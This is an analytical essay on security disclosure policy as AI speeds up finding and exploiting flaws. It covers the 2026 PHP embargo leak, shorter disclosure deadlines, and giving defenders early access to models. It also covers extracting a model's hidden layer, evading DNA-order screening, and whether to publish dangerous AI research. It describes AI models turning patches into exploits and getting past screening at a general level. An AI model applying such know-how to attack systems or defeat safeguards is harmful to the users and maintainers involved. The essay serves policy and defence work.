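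Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied with data from the operating system OpenBSD, where the supply of vulnerabilities did seem to be shrinking. His later work with Stuart Schechter, on a larger data set, still found a decline, but one that began later and was slower than he had first estimated. OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security, so other programs may not improve as much.

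Rescorla's inequality is now more useful than his data, because both sides of it have changed. Automatic updates reduce C_pub by shortening the time that machines stay unpatched. AI tools raise p, at least for flaws that many models can find. Canann (2019) reached a compatible result in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models vendors, users and a hacker. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for new flaws with little effort. Rescorla's doubt therefore matters little for an easily found flaw in a browser that updates itself, but it is still serious for an obscure flaw in software that owners have to update by hand.

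### What an embargo depends on

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions under which coordinated disclosure works, all of which became harder to meet in 2026. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must fix it before attackers rediscover it, and attackers must take longer to build an attack from the released patch than users take to install it.

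#### Attackers may already know

In April Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing for their purchases. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand wondered how many others had found the flaw and kept quiet. Eleven finders in six weeks is about eight a month. If only one in fifty were an attacker, r would be about 0.16 a month, just above the level at which immediate publication beat private notice in the bank example.

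This is only one flaw, and probably an easy one to find. But Anthropic, which reports many flaws to vendors, has also seen flaws rediscovered more often as models improve. In November it said it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

#### Repair may be slower than rediscovery

The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how long a difficult repair can take. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* explains that the PHP project had known about the weakness since 2024 but had not repaired it because nobody knew a way to exploit it, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the project's members could not agree on one. The project later called this an organisational failure.

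On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the weakness to take over a server. The project made the repair its top priority, but it still took 71 days. During that time, Wiz reported another route of attack on 24 August and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September. These companies were helping with the repair, but an attacker with similar tools could have found the same routes just as quickly.

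Maintainers also have far more reports to deal with. The PHP project handled over a hundred that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. In October and November the US government's database of flaws grew by more than 17,000 entries a month, about four times the 2025 average, according to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*. AI helps maintainers write patches, but somebody still has to decide which reports are real and whether a patch will break other people's programs.

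#### Attackers can use the patch before users install it

A patch shows attackers which code the vendor changed, and therefore roughly where the flaw was. Anand used a language model to turn several published patches for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Such work used to take experienced specialists days.

Installation can be nearly as quick, but only where someone else does it for the owner. IPinfo tracked 87,865 websites that did not yet show a fixed version of PHP the day after the patch came out. On five networks whose operators update PHP for their customers, 96 percent of the sites showed a fixed version within two days. On cloud networks, where each owner installs updates, the figure was 13 percent after two days and 23 percent after two weeks. Some owners may have installed the fix without changing the version number their servers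 display, so the true cloud figures could be somewhat higher.

The third condition therefore fails for most of these cloud servers, however long the embargo is. A longer embargo gives the vendor more time to write the patch, but it doesn't make owners install it sooner.

### The PHP leak

The people repairing PHP kept the flaws from the public for ten weeks. They planned to release the patch at 14:00 UTC on 22 October, but the embargo failed in less than a day.

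At about 15:00 on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, along with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. A self-employed consultant, who later apologised, was one of the first people to post them. The consultant explains in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* that the contact who passed on the news had said there was no embargo. The numbers didn't show how the flaws worked, but the PHP team brought the release forward a day in response.

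Half an hour after that announcement, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread. *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by the web-filtering company Fastly, dates the first scanning tool named after the flaws to 03:59 the next morning, about eight hours after the video. At 07:41, more than six hours before the agreed time, Chainguard, a software-security company that had received the patch in advance, published fixed versions of its own packages. Attackers could then study the patch while most users were still waiting for it.

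Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but told Politico that he had broken the embargo because attackers were already exploiting the flaw, a claim others dispute, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, which gives Lorenc some support. However, attempts do not show that attackers got in, and early publication helped only those who could use Chainguard's packages or work out the repair themselves. Lorenc admitted that the evidence needed to justify such a decision was a grey area, and in this case one company decided for everyone else.

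#### What followed

More than 100 internet addresses had used tools named after the flaws by the time the official patch came out. Not all of them belonged to attackers. Senders labelled about a third of the related traffic that Fastly recorded up to midday on 22 October as defensive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised owners who couldn't patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services did so, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its guidance.

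The damage was much smaller than people had feared. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported on 29 October that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government that required combining the PHP flaw with a second one. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, there had been millions of attempts after three weeks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though more may still be discovered.

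The flaws seem to have been hard to exploit outside a demonstration, because an attacker had to adapt the method to each target. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a test in which five AI models were given a working exploit to adapt to a different website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The other three, all open-weight models, failed, including one that worked for more than 20 hours. This was a single task, but it suggests that attackers without the best closed models lacked the skill to adapt the exploit, even though they knew how it worked.

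The leak itself probably did little harm. Attackers could have learned where to look from the patch anyway, and the leak brought its release forward by only a day. Some owners had less time to prepare, but the alarm helped others to act. Japan's prime minister posted a public warning, which @IT's reporter thought had made it easier for engineers to persuade managers to allow an urgent update. Slow installation was the larger problem. About four weeks after the patch, more than half of the 50 million or so exposed servers still lacked it, according to figures from the scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

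The timing of the leak suggests a limit on embargoes. The information stayed secret while finders and maintainers worked on the repair, and leaked when they had to tell the wider group of companies that would distribute it. A vendor can't avoid telling these companies if it wants everyone to update together, but it can keep this step short and tell each company plainly that an embargo applies.

### Shorter deadlines

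In November Project Zero gave up its 90-plus-30 rule. It now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The wait will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's reasons. Attackers find flaws sooner, so a long embargo is riskier. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so hiding the details for another month protects nobody and may give users a false sense of security. The team also now finds several flaws a week in some programs, up from a few a year, so it can't negotiate a separate timetable for each.

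Anthropic is making a similar change. From 1 January 2027, it will publish details of the most serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, instead of after 90, according to Punto Informatico's *Dettagli sulle vulnerabilità dopo 30 giorni per colpa dell'AI*.

Vendors objected that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, they also told Project Zero that they might have to fix its discoveries before more dangerous flaws, and that some vendors might give up. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, expected volunteer maintainers to burn out.

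Both positions make sense in Arora, Telang and Xu's model. Faster rediscovery raises losses during the secret period and so shortens the best deadline. But a deadline that the vendor can't meet is worse than none, as the one-month row of the table shows. Thirty days may be reasonable if AI speeds up repairs as much as it speeds up attacks, and Project Zero's delay until 2028 gives vendors time to find out whether it does. Thirty days would have been too short for PHP. If Calif had followed a strict 30-day rule, it would have published the details on 10 September, almost six weeks before a patch existed.

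The two companies disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Project Zero ignores severity when setting dates because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one. But a severe flaw does more damage if they do find it, so each month of secrecy adds more expected harm. Under the model, a severe flaw should therefore have a shorter deadline than a mild one that is equally difficult to repair, and Anthropic's policy is consistent with this. Project Zero's uniform rule is easier to run, which matters more when a team has several flaws a week to report.

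Project Zero has also tried announcing that it has reported a flaw in a named product, without giving technical details. TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before* explains that this warns companies that build on the product that a patch is coming. It is an existence disclosure, like Google's announcement about its quantum circuits, and has the same weakness, because an attacker with an AI tool learns which program to search. The team expects the announcements to give attackers little help, but that is less certain now that searching takes little effort.

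### Giving defenders a better model first

If attackers and defenders both rely on AI models, a company that trains such models can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before attackers get it. The company can do this without mentioning any particular flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* is an attempt to work out how long the head start should last.

Landolt and his colleagues describe a game between a laboratory, an attacker and a defender. The laboratory moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender alone will have the new model. If it chooses zero, everybody gets the model at once. It can also withhold the model from both sides. The attacker and the defender then race to exploit or repair the same flaws over 48 weeks, knowing which model each of them has.

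Each player can attempt one step a week, and the chance of success depends on the player's model. The attacker must find the flaw and build an exploit. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which another 11 percent of users install each week. Once the patch is released, the attacker can also work backwards from it instead of searching for the flaw. An exploit does damage every week the attacker uses it, though the damage shrinks as more users update.

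The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly probability of success. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an exploit, so an attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks on average. The table shows the same calculation for each model in the paper, for a single flaw and without using the patch as a shortcut.

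| Model that both sides use | Exploit ready (weeks) | Patch released (weeks) | Patch fully installed (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 | 44 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 | 19 |

Better models help attackers and defenders finish sooner, but users still take nine weeks to install a patch. With GPT-4o, the average attacker is ready about four weeks before everyone is safe, and with Mythos Preview, about twelve weeks before. In the full game, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 over these generations if both sides have the same model. Total damage barely changes, because patches also arrive sooner.

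If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers still have Opus 4.6, the patch comes out after about 10 weeks and the exploit is ready after about 12. For two flaws at once, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the laboratory should give only defenders access to the model for 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Withholding the model from everyone works less well because it gives defenders no lead.

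#### Where the numbers come from

The weekly probabilities are estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues gave five copies of GPT-5.1 different professional roles, such as malware specialist and compliance officer, and asked each to estimate the probabilities from the models' published test results. Panels of human experts are useful partly because their members have different knowledge and make different mistakes. Five copies of one model may share the same mistake, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

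The main result depends on the panel's estimates. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated probability of building an exploit in a given week rises from 0.04 to 0.26, more than sixfold, while the probability of writing a patch rises from 0.09 to 0.31, about three and a half times. On the panel's figures, a defender with GPT-4o releases a patch before the attacker is ready, even though the defender has more steps to complete, which the paper stresses. If building exploits had improved only as much as writing patches, an attacker with Mythos Preview would need about 10.5 weeks and would roughly tie with the defender.

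Landolt and colleagues tested how much the result depended on the panel by drawing 150 random sets of probabilities for each change of model, based on the spread of the five copies' answers. A defenders-only period was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. But the test can't detect an error that all five copies share.

The 24-week figure is much less certain than the general preference for a head start. With one flaw instead of two, the best period is 12 weeks. The best period also depends on what each week of delay costs the laboratory. There were no public data on this cost, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one at which an intermediate period was best. They say their method identifies a strategy, not an exact duration.

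The game's installation rate is more realistic than its exploit speed. Steady installation at 11 percent a week gives 22 percent after two weeks, close to the 23 percent that IPinfo found on cloud servers, though more than half of the updates there came in the first two days. The game assumes that an attacker with Mythos Preview takes more than three weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit, but Anand needed 30 minutes. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, this speed mattered least of the five, so the error may not change the policy much.

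The game also has only one laboratory, but in practice a competitor could release an equally capable model during the 24 weeks and end the defenders' lead. GPT-5.5 could already rediscover two of the six flaws linked to Mythos Preview in the comparison described earlier.

#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something like this policy in April 2026. Under Project Glasswing, it gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own software before the public could use the model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox this way, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

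This is good evidence that defenders can use a head start. It doesn't show how many attacks the project prevented, because nobody knows which of the 271 flaws attackers would have found. Firefox is also a favourable case, because Mozilla has its own security engineers and most copies of the browser update themselves. In the game, defenders are a single player who always has the new model, but Glasswing reached only the organisations that Anthropic chose. A volunteer outside the project who maintained a small but widely used program got no head start, and would later face attackers who had the same model.

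OpenAI calls a similar idea the "Defender's Window" and cites the PHP repair as an example. Hacktron's test supports the premise that a gap between models can protect people, since only the two closed models could adapt the exploit. But the PHP case also shows that the advantage can go to waste. Defenders had ten weeks and some of the best models available, yet most cloud servers were still unpatched two weeks after the repair was ready.

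### Three disclosures by AI researchers

AI researchers have used embargoes for very different kinds of flaws. These embargoes have worked best when the researchers could identify the few people who had to act.

#### A language model's hidden layer

In March 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They had found that a customer who sent ordinary queries to a commercial language model could reconstruct its final layer, which the developer meant to keep secret. For two of OpenAI's older models, the attack cost less than $20.

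"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) showed that an attacker could extract a layer of a commercial model through its API. The researchers told every affected company they knew of, including OpenAI and Google, about three months before publishing. They also got OpenAI's approval before extracting layers from its models, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder and more expensive, though not impossible. The paper then described the method in full, but withheld the extracted layers and, at OpenAI's request, the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a measure of its size.

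The embargo suited the problem because a few companies could make the repair on their own servers, and their customers had nothing to install. But within days, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which described a closely related method they had developed independently and estimated the missing number at about 4,096. A much longer embargo would probably have failed, and withholding the number protected it for less than a week.

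#### HAWK

HAWK was a proposed digital signature method, designed to resist quantum computers and under consideration as a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) records that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

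Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no systems to attack or repair. Withholding the method would have protected no one and made it harder for other cryptographers to check the result or look for the same weakness in related designs. The review was an invitation to look for such attacks before HAWK came into use. The same discovery five years after adoption would have raised the problem Google faced with elliptic curves, which is that users need years to change their cryptography.

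#### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous, such as the gene for a toxin. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft began testing whether AI tools for designing proteins could get round these checks. They used the tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and found that the screening software missed many of them. They made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

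Microsoft told the makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists about the weakness in confidence, and they spent about ten months developing and distributing a fix. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. After the fix, the software caught on average 97 percent of the altered proteins judged most likely to remain harmful. The remaining 3 percent could still get through, and so could an order to a company that does no screening.

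The paper disclosed the general weakness but withheld the altered sequences and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds this material and decides who may see it. Applicants must explain who they are and why they need it, and sign an agreement on how they will use it. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is and sets stricter conditions for the higher tiers. Microsoft funded IBBIS to run the arrangement indefinitely. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous and for passing the task to another body if IBBIS closes.

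An embargo is enough only if publication becomes safe once people have installed the repair. Here the repair was incomplete, and the sequences will remain useful to an attacker for as long as some companies don't screen their orders. But other scientists need the details to check the result and improve the software. Tiered access lets them apply for the details without Microsoft publishing them.

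Withholding the details gives only partial protection, because the protein-design tools are publicly available and an expert who reads the paper could generate new sequences without applying to IBBIS. It mainly stops people who could use a ready-made sequence but couldn't design one. IBBIS also has to tell legitimate applicants from dangerous ones, which is difficult, and it may turn away a useful defender who has no institutional backing. It can't recall material it has already shared, and each approval adds another person who could leak it, as the PHP team discovered when it shared its patch.

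## Research directions that have no one to notify

Embargoes have worked best when a researcher could name the few people who had to act. Suppose instead that a researcher who studies the inner workings of language models notices a pattern and suspects that developers could use it to train much more capable models with the same computing power. She has some early results but no method. She fears that the idea would give developers powerful models before anyone knew how to control them.

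A researcher worried about publishing a dangerous research direction has no vendor to notify, because there is no flaw to fix. The companies that could best judge the danger are also the ones most likely to use the idea, so a private warning could cause the harm she wants to prevent. Academics, regulators and safety staff elsewhere might help, but she doesn't know most of them. An embargo would have no natural end, because there is no patch whose release would make publication safe.

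The harm is also harder to prove than it is for a software flaw. Someone who finds a flaw can demonstrate it by attacking her own computer. To show that a research direction works, a researcher would have to develop it into a working method, which would create the danger she wanted to warn about. Most directions fail. If only one in twenty succeeded, a regulator who received twenty warnings would have to guess which one to take seriously. If all twenty researchers kept quiet, the field would lose nineteen harmless papers.

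Researchers have defended three policies for such ideas: publishing early, waiting until someone else publishes, and not publishing at all.

### Publishing a decade early

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about bacteria that nobody could yet make, built entirely from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, but all known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to mirror bacteria. Viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

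They judged the capability to be "likely at least a decade away" and thought it would require large investments. James Smith, one of the 38, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that most synthetic biologists working on the subject say 10 to 30 years. He also mentioned estimates that $500 million to $1 billion would be enough, and said that George Church, another of the 38, thought it might happen within a couple of years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still gave 10 to 30 years in November 2026.

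#### Why they went public

The group knew that a warning would draw attention to a potential means of mass destruction. In a technical report released with the article, they said publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat and gave two reasons for choosing it here.

Well-meaning scientists were the most likely people to create mirror bacteria. Several academics had made it a long-term ambition, and funders had supported work towards it. Scientists would probably have made some of the most dangerous modifications for innocent reasons, such as making the bacteria easier to grow in a laboratory. Nobody had a complete list of these people or could ask them to stop without telling them why.

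The other reason was that malicious groups could do little with the warning for years. Success within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and unrestricted access to specialised supplies. The barriers could stay high if scientists refused to develop certain key components and suppliers monitored who bought the raw materials. The group wanted discussion of these measures to begin before technical progress lowered the barriers.

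Smith says people had speculated about mirror life since the 1800s, and according to the WHO, scientists had informally discussed its risks for decades without assessing them thoroughly. The warning was therefore mainly an attention hazard, since it may have given a future attacker a reason to want mirror bacteria but did not supply the means to make them.

The group also checked its reasoning before publishing. Smith recalls that leading immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity experts looked for flaws in the analysis and found none. Most of the group had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. A lone researcher with a hunch rarely gets this much criticism in private.

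#### What restraint followed

In 2025 two members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Smith adds that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells.

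On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for the life-science research it considers most dangerous. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* reports that the policy's definition of this research explicitly includes creating mirror organisms. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November and quotes critics who fear that the wider restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

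The restraint is incomplete. According to a RAND study summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 account unless the laboratories have since given up the goal. Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving harder than one might think.

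Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Some researchers in the United States and China want to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, because it might help manufacture drugs. A mirror ribosome cannot reproduce and is harmless by itself, but Smith says nobody knows how many difficult steps would remain between it and a living mirror cell. He favours drawing the line early, because technology let researchers come close to breaking a norm against editing the genes of human embryos, and some broke it.

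Early publication has therefore produced real restraint, but that restraint has not been severely tested. Less than two years passed between the warning and the American policy, and nobody could have made mirror bacteria during that time. Scientists also lost little by giving them up. Smith calls the foreseeable benefits "really quite minor", and scientists can make useful mirror molecules by other means.

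The case for early publication is nevertheless strong here, because no defence would be adequate once the bacteria had spread. Medicines might protect some people and crops, but nobody could treat every forest. The warning was therefore meant to prevent anyone from creating the bacteria. The RAND study says that the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. It calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", since the materials and skills are available around the world.

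#### Whether AI allows as much time

A warning about an AI idea seldom comes ten years before anyone can use it. Building a mirror cell requires years of trial and error in the laboratory, which is one reason Smith expects AI to speed it up less than some other biological threats. But a developer who reads about a new way to train a model may be able to try it within days, and AI agents are shortening the delay further. The cost would not stop a large AI company either, because it could afford a billion-dollar project if it expected a much better model. Some AI ideas need more computing power than anyone can yet buy, or a machine that does not exist, as Google's quantum circuits did. An early warning about those ideas could still leave years to prepare.

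Even a long delay is useful only if the people who receive the warning are willing to stop. If a training shortcut made a model impossible to monitor but saved developers only 2 percent of their costs, most might agree not to use it. If it halved their costs, the same warning would encourage them to use it.

Writers also warned that AI might improve itself at an accelerating rate, long before anyone could build a system that did. Defenders of openness think the writers were right to warn people, even though the warning might have encouraged some to build one. The warning persuaded many researchers to take the danger seriously, but it did not stop companies from using AI to speed up AI research. As with mirror life, there were years of notice, but the companies had much more to gain by going ahead.

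### Waiting until someone else publishes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, often keeps quiet about an idea that would matter a great deal if it were true. He reasons that if the idea is necessary for building advanced AI, someone else will eventually publish it, and he can then discuss it freely and do safety research that depends on it. Until then, he can keep thinking about it privately. If the idea is wrong, he thinks keeping it to himself does little harm.

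The argument starts from the same premise as the case for immediate publication, that others will find the idea anyway, but reaches the opposite conclusion. If they will, publishing it is less harmful but also less necessary. Byrnes still publishes when he thinks it will do more good than harm, though he admits that he never knows whether he has judged correctly.

Waiting has a drawback if safety research takes a long time. Suppose the whole field would need 18 months to learn how to control systems based on the researcher's idea, and a small group working privately would progress at a quarter of that pace. If she says nothing, another team will publish the idea in 24 months, and developers will need 6 months after that to build a system.

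The table compares a situation where developers lack only the idea with one where they also lack computing power and can't build the system before month 30, whatever anyone publishes.

| Policy | Safety work finished (month) | Months unprotected if only the idea is missing | Months unprotected if computing power is also missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Wait, and start work when others publish | 42 | 12 | 12 |
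| Wait, but work privately until then | 36 | 6 | 6 |

If developers lack only the idea, publishing it gives safety researchers no lead, because developers start at the same time. The same 12 dangerous months come two years sooner. Unpublished safety work is better in this case because it can be done before anyone is building the system. If developers also lack computing power, publishing is best because the whole field can finish its safety research before month 30. The harm from starting late therefore depends mostly on whether developers lack anything besides the idea.

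Byrnes's policy also depends on the idea becoming public. OpenAI announced o1 but withheld the details of its training method, and another company could likewise discover the researcher's idea and tell nobody. She would then still be waiting for a publication when a system using it appeared. She could watch for signs that somebody had used the idea, such as an unexplained jump in performance, but by then some of the time for safety work would be gone.

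The policy fails completely when making the discovery causes the disaster. If the scientists worried about mirror life had waited for someone else to raise the matter, they might have learned of the danger from the first successful experiment. With most AI ideas, people would probably have some time to respond after the first demonstration, but less if the first system built on the idea were already hard to control.

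### Not publishing at all

Tamsin Leake, also an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 for much stricter secrecy. She thinks almost any idea about AI could be dangerous if it became widely known. Many more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, and they have far more money. An insight into how models work is useful to both groups, so publishing it could help capabilities work more than safety work, even if its discoverer cares only about safety. Leake also thinks safety research needs more time because each step builds on the last, so any speedup in AI development would be especially harmful.

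She tells researchers to ask whether an idea helps safety more than it helps capabilities, not just whether it helps safety at all. She rejects the excuse that an idea is already public, since more attention to it can still do harm. Labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't help much either, because developers can infer from the label that it is powerful. Being small doesn't excuse a contribution that favours capabilities over safety. When she wrote, she saw no adequate way to share such research privately, and she advised people to keep it to themselves.

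Leake's advice to post nothing was less absolute than it sounded. She made an exception for research into what goals an advanced AI should have, as opposed to how to make a system pursue them. She thought publishing such work was generally good, although another researcher doubted that it was harmless. She also said she wanted people to weigh publication more carefully and that they should still do whatever had the best consequences.

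#### The strongest replies

Her critics answered that secrecy would slow safety research more than it slowed AI development. Researchers learn from one another, and many academics would never join a field whose results they couldn't read. Fear of publishing can also stop people from thinking about how AI works, which they need to do to make it safe. One writer who had urged newcomers to screen their ideas for danger later withdrew much of the advice. The writer had been too inexperienced to judge the danger and had made slower progress because of the worry.

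Keeping research private can also let errors persist. A developer who has an idea for improving a model can train a small one and see whether its predictions get better. Someone with a theory about how a model might deceive its makers often has no such test, so she depends more on other people to find her mistakes. If she keeps the theory private, an error in it may survive for years because nobody has had the chance to criticise it.

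The critics also thought Leake overestimated the effect of a single idea. AI researchers publish a huge number of papers, most of which change nothing. Developers ignore most untested suggestions because they already have too many ideas of their own and don't know which ones work. Casually mentioning an idea therefore helps them much less than running the experiments and showing that it works.

This reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because developers can now have agents try ideas that nobody has vouched for. It still holds for ideas whose value becomes clear only in a very large and expensive training run.

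#### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, proposed a simple model of how much the safety field as a whole speeds up capabilities. A writer who adapted it to single publications found its quantities almost impossible to estimate. One of Leake's critics offered rough numbers for a similar comparison. If at least ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and the two groups are equally able, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities by at most 10 percent. Publishing safety research should speed them up by less, so silence would not be worthwhile if it slowed safety research by half.

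The comparison is easier to examine as a formula. Let k be the fraction by which published safety research speeds up capabilities, and h the fraction of its normal pace that safety research would keep under secrecy. If a dangerous system would otherwise arrive in Y years, publication leaves time for

Y/(1 + k)

years of safety research at full pace. Secrecy leaves time for the equivalent of

hY

years. Publication is better when 1/(1 + k) is greater than h.

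With the critic's numbers, k is at most 0.1 and h is 0.5. Over ten years, publication would allow at least 9.1 years' worth of safety research, and secrecy would allow 5. At that value of h, secrecy would allow more only if publishing safety research more than doubled the speed of AI development. But if secrecy slowed safety research by only 5 percent, it would allow 9.5 years' worth, which is more than publication would allow at k = 0.1.

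The argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal ability. Defenders of secrecy point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and it helped OpenAI to turn a system that continued a text into a product that many people could use. Critics dispute how much it sped up AI development. If a few ideas cause most of the damage, though, an average over the whole field is a poor guide to any one of them. That would favour withholding the rare idea that looks unusually useful to developers, such as a cheaper way to train a model, and publishing the rest.

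#### Sharing with a few people

Private sharing could reduce the drawbacks of secrecy. One of Leake's critics suggested that small groups of researchers who trust one another discuss results internally and consider the side effects before publishing more widely. But members may disagree about what is dangerous. One may think another's secret is nonsense and see no harm in refuting it in public.

An "exfohazard" is information that does little harm to the person who knows it but becomes dangerous if many people know it. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that people should keep an idea private if the colleague who told them considers it an exfohazard, even if they disagree. Otherwise, either the dangerous ideas will leak along with the harmless ones, or people will confide only in those who already agree with them. The rule does not apply if the listener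 already knew the idea or later discovers it herself.

A refinement in the ensuing discussion limits the duty to the time she would have needed to find the idea independently. If she would have found it a week later without her colleague, she has to keep it secret only for that week. This would stop a colleague from blocking an idea that she was about to publish. But she would have to judge for herself when she would have found it, and the conversation may have led her towards it without her noticing. The rule can make private discussion safer among people who are honest and careful, but an outsider can't tell whether they are following it.

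### Nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried versions of all three policies before the Second World War and in its first year. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann of Berlin published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Nobody yet knew whether each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms. If it did, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb.

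Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw the danger at once. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was probably looking for the neutrons, and suggested that such results might be kept out of the journals. Joliot-Curie's team found the neutrons and reported them in *Nature* on 18 March. Two groups at Columbia University, one led by Szilard and the other by Enrico Fermi, found them at about the same time and asked a journal to delay their papers.

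Szilard's circle then proposed a general delay in publication, which Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, related American results had already reached the press, and he had little reason to expect that every laboratory would comply. The Columbia groups published in April. On 22 April the Paris team estimated that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it made a chain reaction look very likely. Two days later the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of a nuclear explosive. In Britain, the Paris results prompted the physicist George Thomson to ask officials for uranium to experiment on.

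Secrecy grew after the war began. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. They told the British government and did not publish. Later that year the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to let a committee review papers on fission and hold back sensitive ones. Fermi and Szilard withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite would be suitable for a reactor. German physicists also measured graphite, got discouraging results, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made.

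#### How the three policies fared

When Joliot-Curie published, a bomb was possible only in theory, and more than six years passed before anyone used one. Governments had ample time to react, but they reacted by starting weapons programmes. A scientist who heard the warning about mirror life could reduce the danger by stopping, whereas a country that gave up fission research in 1939 would have been safe only if its enemies did the same. AI companies that fear one another's progress are closer to the governments' position.

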